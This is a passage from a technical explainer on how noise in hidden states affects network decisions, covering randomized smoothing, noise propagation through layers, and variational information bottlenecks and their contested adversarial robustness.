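None of these controls shows that the network uses the information a probe decodes. Suppose the robot's state has two coordinates, a and b, that both equal 1 when the door is on the right and −1 when it is on the left. A probe can decode the door's side equally well from either coordinate, regardless of which one the robot uses.

An experimenter can test whether the robot uses b by swapping values between inputs. Suppose the state is for a door on the right, and b is replaced with its value from an image with the door on the left. If the robot's score is simply a, nothing changes. If the score is 2a + b, it falls from 3 to 1. The robot still turns right, so the effect of b appears in the score but not in the action. If the score is a + b, it falls from 2 to 0, and only swapping both coordinates reverses the decision. When information is redundant, the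 experimenter therefore needs to swap each part separately and then both together.

Deleting a direction, for example by setting the coordinate along it to its average value, is simpler than swapping values but less reliable. If the output doesn't change, the network may be using another copy of the same information. A change in output may occur only because the altered state is unlike any that occurred in training. Swapped values at least come from real inputs, although their combination with the rest of the state may still be unusual. In either test, moving the state the same distance in random directions shows how much of the effect any disturbance of that size would cause.

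Wei and colleagues swapped the model's inputs. Spectator's forecast score was 16.0% with the correct brain scans, 9.4% with no scans, and 6.7% with another person's scans from the same moment of the same film. The model's forecasts therefore depend on the individual's own brain activity, but this test does not show which directions of the state are responsible. Swapping only the top 96 components between two people, and then only the remaining 1,952, would connect the result to the probe curve.

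The heads in Todorov and Sabatelli's design clearly use the bottleneck, since they receive nothing else. Jang and Ryoo likewise changed which directions the planner uses, so their success rates measure use directly. But the original planner weights all 192 directions equally, so its behaviour doesn't show that it relied on the selected ones.

The two coordinates in the tutoring model are not a bottleneck for predicting future events, because the part of the network that makes those predictions reads all 320 numbers. Wu and colleagues also trained a version on events in shuffled order, and could still read the two quantities from its hidden state with correlations of 0.80 and 0.94. But on correctly ordered data, the changes in those readings over time had a correlation of −0.42 with the real pattern of change, so they tended to run in the opposite direction. To test whether the normal model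 uses the two coordinates, an experimenter could swap them between two learners while leaving the rest of the hidden state in place, and then swap the rest instead. If the predictions followed the rest of the hidden state, the two coordinates would be an accurate summary of the state, but the network would not need that summary.

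## How noise in a hidden state reaches a decision

The robot's decision depends on a single score, w · h, where w holds the weight of each coordinate of the hidden state h. Isotropic Gaussian noise ε changes this score by

w · ε = w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w_dε_d.

Each term is an independent normal number with variance wᵢ²σ², and the variances add up. The change is therefore normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The decision flips if the change goes the wrong way by more than the margin m, so

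P(flip) = Φ(−m / (σ‖w‖)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x.

For a state with d = 4,096 coordinates, a readout vector w of length one and a margin of 3σ, the noise vector is about 64σ long, 21 times the margin. Yet the decision flips with probability Φ(−3) = 0.00135, about once in 740 trials, because the noise along w has a standard deviation of σ. Almost all of the noise lies in the 4,095 directions perpendicular to w, where it doesn't affect the score.

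The ratio m/‖w‖ is the distance D from the state to the decision boundary, where the score equals the threshold. In terms of the relative noise amplitude α, the formula becomes

P(flip) = Φ(−√d · D / (α‖h‖)).

If D is a tenth of the state's length and d = 4,096, noise twice as long as the state (α = 2) flips the decision in 0.07% of trials, and noise four times as long flips it in 5.5%. With d = 64, noise as long as the state flips it in 21%. At a fixed α, noise is therefore less likely to flip the decision when the state is wider.

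The formula applies to one input at a time, and using the average margin can give the wrong flip rate. If 90% of inputs have a margin of 3.3σ and the rest have 0.3σ, the average is 3σ, but the decision flips in 3.9% of trials, not the 0.13% the formula gives for 3σ. Nearly all the flips come from the inputs with the smaller margin.

When there are many possible answers, each alternative to the chosen answer has its own decision boundary. The chance that noise changes the answer is at most the sum of the flip probabilities for these boundaries. For a language model with 128,256 tokens, where all the alternatives are equally close to being chosen, each boundary must be at least 5.25σ away to keep this sum below 1%, compared with 2.33σ when there are only two answers.

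### When compression makes a decision less reliable

Suppose the robot's state stores which side the door is on in 36 coordinates. Each equals 0.5σ for a door on the right and −0.5σ for one on the left, plus independent noise of standard deviation σ. A single coordinate has the wrong sign 31% of the time. The sum of all 36 has a signal of 18σ and noise of 6σ, a ratio of 3, so its sign is wrong 0.13% of the time.

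A bottleneck that keeps any 4 of these coordinates reduces both the signal and the noise to 2σ, so their ratio is 1 and the error rate rises to 16%. But a bottleneck that keeps only one number, the sum of all 36 coordinates, loses no information needed for the decision.

In general, the signal is a vector, here of length 3σ, and the best readout after a projection has a ratio equal to the length of the projected signal divided by σ. Four random directions keep on average 4/36 of the signal's squared length, which again gives a ratio of about 1. Even a projection that keeps 35 directions loses the whole signal if all 35 are perpendicular to it. The number of directions kept is therefore a poor guide to reliability unless one also knows which directions they are.

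Averaging works this well only if the noise is independent across coordinates. For noise with covariance matrix Σ, the standard deviation of the score is √(wᵀΣw) instead of σ‖w‖. If the noise in each pair of the 36 coordinates has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the sum grows from 6σ to 12.7σ, and the error rate rises from 0.13% to 7.9%.

### Noise before and after the bottleneck

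In the example above, the noise enters before the bottleneck, so the projection scales signal and noise together and larger weights do not help. Larger weights do help against noise that enters after the bottleneck, for instance when imprecise hardware stores its output.

Let the bottleneck compute z = c(h₁ + … + h₃₆), and let further noise of standard deviation σ disturb z. The ratio of signal to total noise is then

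18c / √(36c² + 1).

| Weight c on each coordinate | Ratio | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/36 | 0.49 | 31% |
| 1/6 | 2.12 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 2.96 | 0.15% |

As c grows, the later noise becomes negligible and the ratio approaches 3, the limit set by the earlier noise. If something restricts the size of z, the network can instead send the signal through several coordinates with independent noise, which also raises their joint capacity.

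Arias-Castro and Eldar (2011), in *Noise Folding in Compressed Sensing*, analysed the two kinds of noise together. In compressed sensing, a device records a few weighted sums of a long signal. With k sums of d numbers, noise of variance σ₀² in the signal and noise of variance σ² in the recordings combine to

σ² + (d/k)σ₀²

per recorded number. This is exact for some matrices and approximately true for the random ones in common use. Compressing 4,096 numbers to 64 therefore multiplies the variance of the earlier noise by 64. They call the effect noise folding, because each recorded number combines noise from all the original coordinates, including those without any signal.

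These matrices roughly preserve the signal's length. A projection onto perpendicular directions of length one, like the fixed one in Todorov and Sabatelli's agents, leaves the noise per coordinate at σ₀ but multiplies a typical signal's length by √(k/d), so the ratio of signal to noise is the same. For 36 coordinates and 4 random sums, folding raises the noise to 3σ, which is also the signal's length, so the ratio is 1, as found above. This loss occurs when the signal is unrelated to the projection, so an encoder that trains with the projection in place can avoid it.

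### How normalisation lets ignored noise matter

Discarding the noise perpendicular to w does not help a linear readout that already uses the best direction, because that noise never affected the score. It can help a badly trained readout that gives weight to useless coordinates, or nonlinear layers that respond to the length of the state.

Layer normalisation is the most common example. In a wide state, random noise is almost perpendicular to the state, so by Pythagoras the noisy state has length

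‖h + ε‖ ≈ ‖h‖√(1 + α²).

Normalisation scales the noisy state back to the standard length, which divides the original signal by √(1 + α²). The signal shrinks to 71% of its size when α = 1 and to 24% when α = 4.

The noise along the readout shrinks by the same factor, so a comparison of two logits flips as often as before, but the model's confidence still changes. If the logit for "yes" is 4 higher than the logit for "no", "yes" gets 98.2% of their combined probability. At α = 1, the difference typically shrinks to 2.83 and the share for "yes" falls to 94.4%.

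A fixed threshold leads to more errors. Suppose a normalised state with 4,096 coordinates and length 64 scores 10 on a readout w of length one, and the threshold is 6. Noise with σ = 1 gives α = 1. Without another normalisation, the decision flips about once in 32,000 trials. Normalising again shrinks the score to 7.07 and the noise along w to 0.71, so the decision flips about once in 15 trials. If a projection first removes the noise outside a 64-dimensional subspace containing both the state and w, α drops to 1/8 and the decision flips about once in 26,000 trials. Nearly all the errors without the projection therefore come from noise that wouldn't affect a linear readout if the state weren't normalised again.

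Trained language models use the same mechanism. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies neurons in GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B that write mostly into directions that the unembedding maps to almost nothing, yet strongly influence the output through layer normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports a test on three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium. Replacing their activations with the average lowered the entropy of the model's predictions by over 3%, but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In a version without layer normalisation, neither changed.

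In *Tracing distinguishability through transformer processing with stochastic LayerNorm*, Murphy (2026) modified transformers so that wherever a layer reads the residual stream, the state is normalised, given isotropic noise and normalised again. Normalised coordinates have an RMS of 1, so σ and α are equal here. He limited the total information these reads could carry and fine-tuned GPT-2 small and an image model under that limit. Both behaved much like the originals until the limit fell below about 10,000 nats (14,400 bits). Divided evenly over GPT-2's 25 reads of 768 numbers, that corresponds to an α of roughly 0.7 at each read, but the actual division was uneven, and the final readout was protected most from noise. Because the models were fine-tuned with the noise, the result does not show how much the original models could tolerate.

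### Random and worst-case changes

An attacker who knows w can reach the boundary with a change of length D by pushing the state straight towards it. A random direction typically has only 1/√d of its length along w, so a random change must be about √d times as long. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves this for linear classifiers, up to constant factors and with high probability. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, a change of 3σ straight towards the boundary always reaches it, while a random change must be about 192σ long for its typical component along w to be 3σ.

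They also considered an attacker who can choose any change within a random k-dimensional subspace. The shortest successful change is then about √(d/k) times D. If k is 1% of d, the attacker needs a change only about ten times as long as with full freedom.

For nonlinear classifiers the result still holds if the boundary is nearly flat, and the limit on its curvature becomes stricter as k/d falls. Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four combinations of image network and dataset. With subspaces as small as 1% of the dimensions, the average distances were 4% to 10% above the prediction. This is good evidence for flat boundaries at that scale, but the comparison did not include a single random direction, which requires the flattest boundary. Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, derived related bounds for other kinds of random noise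 and found them accurate for image networks too.

The flip formula also works in reverse. If noise of standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ below one half, a linear boundary must be at distance

D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an example with images of 3,072 numbers. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary 0.23 away, although the noise vectors are about 5.54 long. When they searched for the nearest errors of several image networks, most test images lay close to this prediction. A network trained against attacks deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. So a classifier can do well under random noise and still be easy to attack, without any strangely shaped boundary.

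A related limit holds for any classifier. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of the noisy points lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where μ is the error rate. If noise flips one decision in 740, this distance is 3σ.

These tests perturbed images, but the geometry is the same for any vector. Language models show a similar difference between random and targeted changes to their input. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares HotFlip, an attack that picks harmful token replacements, with random replacements at the same positions. HotFlip raised the prediction loss more than random replacement in all six models, at both 5% and 30% of tokens replaced. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain failures of Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B by the direction of an internal change relative to the readout, because a large change can leave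 an answer intact while a smaller one breaks it.

### Randomized smoothing

Noise can also provide a guarantee against worst-case changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, run a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and return the most common answer. If the top answer has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no change shorter than

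R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer of the combined, "smoothed" classifier. With two answers, this simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

To see why, suppose an attacker shifts the input by δ. Many classifiers would give answer A with probability p_A before the shift. The one that suffers most from the shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and it gives answer A afterwards with probability

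Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This probability stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and it is at least as high for every other classifier, so the proof assumes nothing about the network. For a linear classifier, R is exactly the distance D to the boundary.

The noise can enter at a hidden layer instead. Suppose the robot adds noise with σ = 0.1 to its 512-number state, and 99% of the noisy copies produce a right turn. Then no change to the state with length below 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 can alter the majority decision. This guarantee applies only to the majority decision, and a single noisy run still goes wrong 1% of the time.

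The guarantee for the hidden state also does not directly cover changes to the camera image, because the encoder may magnify them. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) converts a guarantee for the hidden state into one for the input. If the encoder never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor L, called its Lipschitz constant, a radius of R at the hidden state becomes R/L at the input. With L = 50, the robot's 0.23 becomes 0.0047. A tight value of L is hard to compute for most networks, so Zeng and colleagues built encoders from layers with L = 1. Smoothing at the hidden layer also saved time, since only the later layers had to process every noisy copy. Certifying a small image took about 8 seconds, compared with 12 for smoothing at the input, but performance was somewhat worse.

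In a transformer, a guarantee based on noise in one token's residual stream covers only changes to that vector. A change to the prompt can also alter other tokens' vectors, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

A designed bottleneck makes the guarantee much broader. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) projects an input onto a few perpendicular directions, then adds the noise. The answer stays the same under every change to the input whose projection is shorter than R. The safe region is therefore a ball in the retained directions, extended without limit along the null space, which contains the directions the projection discards.

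The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all agree, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A exceeds 0.99993, which gives R = 3.81σ. In 4,096 dimensions, the noise is 64σ long. At a fixed α and state length, σ falls as 1/√d, so this largest radius falls at the same rate. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proves an upper limit that depends on the input dimension in the same way. Cohen and colleagues are less pessimistic about large images because these stay recognisable at higher σ.

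### How noise grows or fades through layers

A deep network transforms both the state and the noise before the readout. For small noise, its effect on a later state h′ is approximately Jε. Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in each coordinate of h′ per unit change in each coordinate of h. The relative amplitude changes by a factor of about

α′/α ≈ (‖J‖_F / √d) · (‖h‖ / ‖h′‖),

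where ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of J's squared entries. The term ‖J‖_F/√d is the typical stretch of a random direction, and ‖h′‖/‖h‖ is the stretch of the state itself. Noise therefore fades relative to the state if the layers stretch the state more than they stretch a random direction.

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) measured how Gaussian noise added at one layer of VGG-19, an image network, affected later layers. They scaled the noise to 10% of the length of that layer's input. The relative error it caused shrank rapidly from layer to layer. Individual trained layers were much less sensitive to noise than layers with random weights. Another network, AlexNet, was less sensitive when trained on correct labels than on shuffled ones. Arora and colleagues argued that if noise does little harm, a network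 with far fewer parameters can approximate the original, and they used this to explain why large networks do well on new data.

Noise can shrink relative to the state without making a decision more reliable. Suppose each layer doubles 10 of 512 directions, including the direction of the state itself, and halves the rest. One layer reduces α to 28% of its original value and two reduce it to 15%, but more layers cannot bring it below 14%, because the noise within the 10 doubled directions grows along with the signal. A readout that uses only those directions has the same signal-to-noise ratio after every layer, so noise flips its decision equally often.

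The same effect can occur in the residual stream without any stretching. If later layers do not respond to the noise and add long perpendicular vectors to the stream, α falls because the state is longer, but the margin of the original signal and the noise along its direction stay the same.

In language models, the stretching is very uneven. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B and multiplied them across its 32 layers. They used the effective rank to measure how many directions carry most of a small change. This is the exponential of the entropy of the squared stretches, normalized to sum to one. It was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the full stack. In OLMo 3 7B, the full-stack figure fell from about 326 before training to 42 afterwards, so most of this narrowing comes from training.

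They conclude that only about seven of 4,096 directions "survive end-to-end", but the effective rank can be low even when no direction is lost. For example, if seven directions stretch 100-fold and the other 4,089 keep their length, the effective rank is about 12. The measurement does show that sensitivity to small changes is concentrated in a few directions. In this example, random noise grows about fourfold, whereas a change of the same length along one of the seven stretched directions grows 100-fold.

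Multiplying the largest stretch of each layer can greatly overstate how much the layers together stretch a small change. If two layers each stretch one direction tenfold and leave the others unchanged, the largest total stretch is 100-fold when the first layer's stretched output lies along the direction that the second stretches, but only tenfold when the two are perpendicular. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) found that training makes each layer of the Pythia language models stretch small changes more, but makes the stretched directions of consecutive layers less aligned. Fernando and Guitchounts also found that the main directions of neighbouring layers overlap little more than random directions would.

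### Where the linear account breaks

The Jacobian describes only very small changes. A ReLU unit with an input of −1 outputs zero and has a derivative of zero, so the linear approximation predicts that noise has no effect. But noise with σ = 0.5 switches the unit on in 2.3% of trials.

Nonlinear layers can also turn zero-mean noise into a systematic shift. If 36 ReLU units each have an input of 0, independent noise with σ = 1 raises the sum of their outputs by 14.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The flip formula assumes an average change of zero, but here nearly every trial moves the score in the same direction, and averaging over more units makes the shift more consistent.

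Attention can change more abruptly. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) analyses a simplified attention layer whose input has a correlation ρ with its noisy version. With normalised states, ρ = 1/√(1 + α²), the same factor by which normalisation shrinks the signal. If the attention pattern stays fixed, the correlation between the clean and noisy outputs falls in proportion to ρ. But in a wide layer with random weights, each token attends almost entirely to one other token, and noise can change which one. The two outputs then come from different tokens and are uncorrelated, so the average correlation is ρ multiplied by the probability that the pattern stays the same. The analysis leaves out residual connections, which would preserve part of the original state even when the pattern changes.

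The Jacobian can also underestimate the harm from larger noise when the state lies on an activation plateau. The derivatives there are small, but they don't measure how far the state is from the plateau's edge.

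## Training bottlenecks with noise

A network can learn to tolerate noise in a bottleneck if noise is added there during training. The classifier then receives noisy values, and the encoder can reduce errors by moving states that need different answers further apart. Noise also makes the number of bits in the bottleneck finite, so training can penalize each bit. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) combined noise with this penalty in a method called the variational information bottleneck (VIB).

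### How the variational information bottleneck works

For each input x, an encoder network outputs two numbers for each of K coordinates, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The value of the coordinate is then

z = μ + σε,

where ε is a fresh standard normal number. A classifier reads only z and gives each possible answer y a probability q(y|z). All the randomness is in ε, which doesn't depend on the weights, so gradient descent can adjust μ and σ like any other outputs.

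The loss for an input with correct answer y is

−log q(y|z) + β KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)),

averaged over draws of ε. Here p(z|x) is the encoder's normal distribution for this input, and r(z) is a standard normal distribution that is the same for every input. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the first distribution is from the second and is zero only if they are identical. In this notation, β is the compression penalty itself.

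Each term stands in for a part of the information bottleneck objective that is too hard to compute. The first concerns the task information, I(z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|z). Computing H(Y|z) would require the true probability of each answer given z, and the classifier has only its estimate q. A wrong estimate can only increase the average surprise, so the average of −log q(y|z) is never below H(Y|z). Therefore

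I(z; Y) ≥ H(Y) − average of −log q(y|z).

The dataset fixes H(Y), so reducing the ordinary classification loss raises a guaranteed minimum for the task information.

The second term concerns I(x; z), the information z carries about the input. This information equals the average KL divergence between p(z|x) and p(z), the distribution of z over all inputs. Because p(z) mixes one normal distribution for every possible input, Alemi and colleagues replace it with r(z). The replacement increases the average divergence by KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)), which is never negative, so the average penalty is an upper limit on the number of bits z carries about the input.

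### Why noise alone does not limit information

Without the penalty, the network could make the noise negligible. If σ were fixed, the encoder could use larger weights to enlarge every μ, and the noise, which is added afterwards, would not grow with it. An encoder that chooses σ can make it tiny instead. Alemi and colleagues observed that as β approached zero, σ shrank towards zero and the network became almost deterministic.

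For one coordinate, the KL penalty is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

in nats, where one nat is 1.44 bits. The μ² term makes large codes expensive, and the −ln σ² term makes small noise expensive. Suppose the robot encodes a door on the right as +μ and a door on the left as −μ. All three codes below have μ = 3σ, so each gives the wrong side in 0.13% of trials.

| μ | σ | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6.49 |
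| 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.66 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 5.92 |

The middle row achieves this ratio with the smallest upper bound on the information in the code. The bound is ½ log₂(1 + 3²) ≈ 1.66 bits, the capacity of a coordinate with a signal-to-noise ratio of 9. The code carries only 0.99 bits about the door. The bound is 0.67 bits higher because the values of z form two clusters and r(z) has only one.

In *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks*, Kirsch, Lyle and Gal (2020) use a simpler version that adds noise of fixed size and penalises the squared length of the noisy code. This is closely related to VIB, because μ² is the only part of the KL penalty that can change when σ is fixed. They note that without a limit on size, a network could store all its information in one very large integer. A limit on size without noise doesn't work either, since the network can shrink the code and still distinguish the values.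 In their test, shrinking a noiseless code left the training error unchanged until rounding interfered, whereas with noise the error rose as the code shrank.

### Results on digits and photographs

Alemi and colleagues first tested VIB on MNIST with K = 256 noisy coordinates and a linear classifier. The best version misclassified 1.13% of test images, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network and 1.34% for one with dropout. Another method, which penalises overconfident predictions, had reached 1.17%, only four more errors than VIB on the 10,000 test images, so VIB was a good regulariser but not clearly the best.

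The networks did best when the penalty let the code carry roughly 10 to 100 bits about each image. With more bits, they fitted the training images better than the test images. Below log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, the error rate rose sharply because the code could no longer distinguish all ten digits.

At K = 256, the collapse happened once β rose above about 0.01, which is surprisingly low. Each of the 3.32 bits that identify the digit gives a full bit of information about the label, so the exact objective would keep them at any β below 1. The collapse at such a low β therefore probably comes from the approximations or the training process. With K = 2, predictions were still good at β = 0.1.

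The two-coordinate networks made more errors but followed the same pattern as β changed. Because z had only two coordinates, Alemi and colleagues could plot each image's distribution as an ellipse. As β rose, the ellipses grew relative to the distances between them. At moderate values of β, ellipses for the same digit overlapped while those for different digits stayed apart, so the classifier could identify the digit but z no longer identified the image. At higher values, ellipses for different digits overlapped too.

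For a harder test, they took 1,536 features that a trained network had computed from ImageNet photographs and passed them through 1,024 noisy coordinates. With β = 0.01, the classifier labeled 80.12% of images correctly and z carried about 45 bits per image, compared with the 10 bits needed to identify one of 1,000 classes. With β = 0, accuracy was 78.87% and z carried over 10,000 bits. A version without noise reached 78.75%. All three versions used the same number of coordinates, so the bottleneck came from limiting the information in z rather than its width. The original network was slightly more accurate than all of them, at 80.4%.

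### The dispute over adversarial robustness

Alemi and colleagues also reported that VIB networks resisted adversarial inputs, which an attacker has changed slightly to cause an error. They expected this because small, idiosyncratic changes to an image should be hard to pass through a noisy bottleneck. On MNIST, an attack that searches for the smallest effective change reduced ordinary networks to 0% accuracy, while VIB networks did much better over a broad range of β.

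"Deep Variational Information Bottleneck" tested an attack that altered 30 ImageNet photographs to make networks label them as soccer balls. The attack succeeded on all 30 photographs with the ordinary networks and on 17 of the 30 with VIB. The changes had an average length of 43 for VIB, compared with 6 for the version without noise. However, VIB also misclassified the other 13 photographs as something other than soccer balls.

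In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021) repeated the MNIST experiment with stronger attacks. They first used the original study's fast gradient sign attack, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, in whichever direction increases the loss. VIB again did much better than an ordinary network.

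VIB networks scored above 10% even when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5. With pixel values from 0 to 1, such an attacker can turn every image solid grey, so no classifier should do better than the 10% expected from guessing. The attack must have missed changes that would have worked, so the result overstates the networks' robustness.

Korshunova and colleagues then used projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps from a random starting point. With enough restarts and a maximum change of 0.2 per pixel, this attack reduced VIB's accuracy to zero. They concluded that the earlier robustness was probably due to gradient obfuscation, in which the loss is so flat or irregular around an image that its slope doesn't lead the attacker to nearby errors.

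Some of the advantage remained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. These networks used a variant of VIB, the conditional entropy bottleneck, which compares each code with a distribution for its class instead of one distribution for all inputs. Under the strongest combination of attacks, ordinary networks scored 0% and some bottleneck networks scored significantly higher, up to 15.8%. The scores varied greatly between training runs, and a stronger attack might lower them. Korshunova and colleagues called the evidence for any gain over an undefended network inconclusive.

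Korshunova and colleagues also built a toy problem to show how the method can fail even when the test has no hidden errors. One feature runs from 0 to 10 for one class and from −10 to 0 for the other, so its sign always identifies the class. A second feature lies between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the class 90% of the time. An ideal bottleneck would pass only one bit, the sign of the first feature. A change of 1 could then flip the prediction only in the tenth of cases where that feature is near zero. The trained VIB classifier also relied on the second feature, and changing that feature by 1 was enough to fool it. They could not say whether the approximate objective or the training method was responsible.

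Later papers have not settled whether training bottlenecks with noise makes networks robust to attack. Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024), in *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, reported that their method was more accurate than VIB and at least as robust on photographs and film reviews. Their loss adds a reward for uncertain predictions, up to a limit. For photographs, they used the same two kinds of attack as the 2016 study, but without the repeated restarts that had reduced VIB's accuracy to zero. Kirsch and colleagues had also found that their noisy networks resisted attacks on CIFAR-10 better than ordinary ones, but Korshunova and colleagues did not retest those networks.

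A noisy bottleneck may not be enough to protect against an attacker, because the attacker changes the input x, not the code z, and the encoder may magnify the change. The KL penalty limits the size of the codes and of the noise. Unlike the latent smoothing method of Zeng and colleagues, it doesn't directly limit how far apart the encoder places nearby inputs.

### Gaussian noise without a bit penalty

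A simpler method adds Gaussian noise to the layers of an ordinary network during training and leaves the loss as it is. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, calculated what this does on average. For small noise, it has nearly the same effect as adding a penalty

R = ½ Σ σ_k² Tr(J_kᵀ H J_k),

where the sum runs over the noisy layers, σ_k is the noise at layer k, J_k is the Jacobian from that layer to the output, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. When the loss is half the squared error, H is the identity and R is half the sum of σ_k²‖J_k‖_F². The network therefore pays for every direction in which a small disturbance would change its output.

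For a decision between two answers with a single score w · h, the penalty for noise at h becomes

R = ½ σ²‖w‖² p(1 − p),

where p is the probability of one answer. The first part, σ‖w‖, is the standard deviation of the noise in the score. If it equals 1, R is 0.125 at p = 0.5 but only 0.005 at p = 0.99. The network can reduce the penalty by making the score less sensitive to noise or by moving inputs away from the decision boundary. Camuto and colleagues found that noise training produced larger margins and confidence levels that better matched the actual accuracy.

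To check the formula, they trained networks with R in place of the noise. The loss on test images followed nearly the same course as it did with noise. They also showed that R penalises functions that oscillate rapidly as the input changes, and that this penalty is strongest in the later layers. This makes sense because noise from every earlier layer passes through the later ones.

The network can still reduce this penalty by scaling up its hidden activations. If a ReLU layer doubles its outputs and the next layer halves its weights, the network computes the same function, but the ReLU layer's contribution to R falls to a quarter. A tanh layer cannot do this because its outputs stay between −1 and 1, and normalising the state just before adding the noise also prevents it. The network cannot reduce the penalty from input noise this way either, because it cannot scale up the data.

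Gaussian dropout multiplies each coordinate by random noise instead of adding noise to it, so the network can't reduce the noise's relative effect by making its activations larger. Each coordinate h becomes h(1 + σε), where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The added noise has standard deviation σ|h|, so doubling the coordinate doubles its noise too. *Gaussian dropout as an information bottleneck layer* argues that such a layer can therefore replace VIB's noisy layer without an extra term in the loss. The paper tested this in an image generator, but the aim was to make the model use its bottleneck, not to make it tolerate noise.

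Multiplicative noise preserves large differences in magnitude, so this limit is not absolute. With σ = 0.1, a classifier can easily tell apart the values 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. A choice among these four values carries 2 bits, and a wider range would carry more. A coordinate of exactly zero receives no noise.

### Dropping coordinates instead of blurring them

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Drop-Bottleneck*, remove whole coordinates. During training, the method sets coordinate i to zero with probability p_i, and it learns a separate p_i for every coordinate. The compression penalty is proportional to

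Σ (1 − p_i) H(h_i),

where H(h_i) is the entropy of the coordinate, estimated by sorting its values into bins. Suppose one of the robot's coordinates stores the side of the door and another the colour of the walls, with one bit each. If training sets the drop probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, the coordinates contribute 0.9 and 0.1 bits. Enlarging a coordinate doesn't protect it, because zero is zero whatever the original value was.

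After training, the network can keep every coordinate with p_i below 0.5 and delete the rest. In the example, it keeps the door and deletes the walls. The resulting state is narrower and has no randomness, whereas VIB keeps all K coordinates.

The penalty equals the true information only if the coordinates are independent. If ten coordinates each store the door, the formula gives up to 10 bits, although together they contain only one. The penalty therefore discourages copies, so the method tends to remove redundancy that could protect the decision from noise. Ordinary dropout encourages copies because it removes coordinates at random, and a spare copy may survive.

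Kim and colleagues used the method to help agents explore mazes. Some exploration methods reward an agent for seeing something unexpected, so it can keep watching a television that shows random images indefinitely. Their agent measured novelty using only features that helped relate one moment to the next, and random images don't help with that. It achieved the best results at the time in several noisy mazes, and its results got worse when Drop-Bottleneck was replaced with VIB. They also reported that Drop-Bottleneck resisted adversarial images better than VIB, but given the 2021 re-examination, beating VIB is weak evidence of robustness.

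### Steering a robot through a compact code

In current robotics, a VIB layer can give a learning program a small set of controls. Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Residuals*, started with robot policies that had learned from human demonstrations but often failed. They added a VIB layer between the part of the policy that processes the camera images and the part that generates movements. They then froze the whole policy and used reinforcement learning to train a small network that shifts the code:

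z′ = z + λΔz.

The frozen policy turns the shifted code into a sequence of movements, so the small network learns which existing movements to use and when, and doesn't have to control every motor command.

On four tasks with real robot arms, this raised the average success rate by 33.7 percentage points. In the hardest one, putting banknotes into a wallet, success rose from 20% to 77.5%. Each result comes from a single training run. In a simulated task where the original policy succeeded about 40% of the time, Yu and colleagues varied the width of the code:

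| Coordinates in z | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 68% |
| 8 | 98% |
| 16 | 98% |
| 32 | 99% |
| 64 | 94% |
| 128 | 91% |

Four coordinates probably discard information the task needs, while 128 give the learning program too large a space to search. Shifting the uncompressed features worked worse than shifting the code.

The noise itself had little effect. Raising β from 0.00001 to 0.001 increased the typical σ from 0.002 to 0.16 but barely changed the learning curves. A bottleneck with neither noise nor a KL penalty did about as well on one further task and slightly worse on another. Yu and colleagues keep a weak penalty mainly to stop the codes from growing or shrinking arbitrarily, since the effect of adding a shift to a code depends on the code's size.

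### Why a wider bottleneck can train more reliably

The narrowest code that can hold the information may be hard to learn. In *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*, Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) trained a noisy bottleneck on videos of a swinging pendulum. The encoder compresses two consecutive frames, and training rewards codes that predict the code one frame later. The estimated information stopped rising once the code had two coordinates, which matches the pendulum's two state variables, angle and angular velocity.

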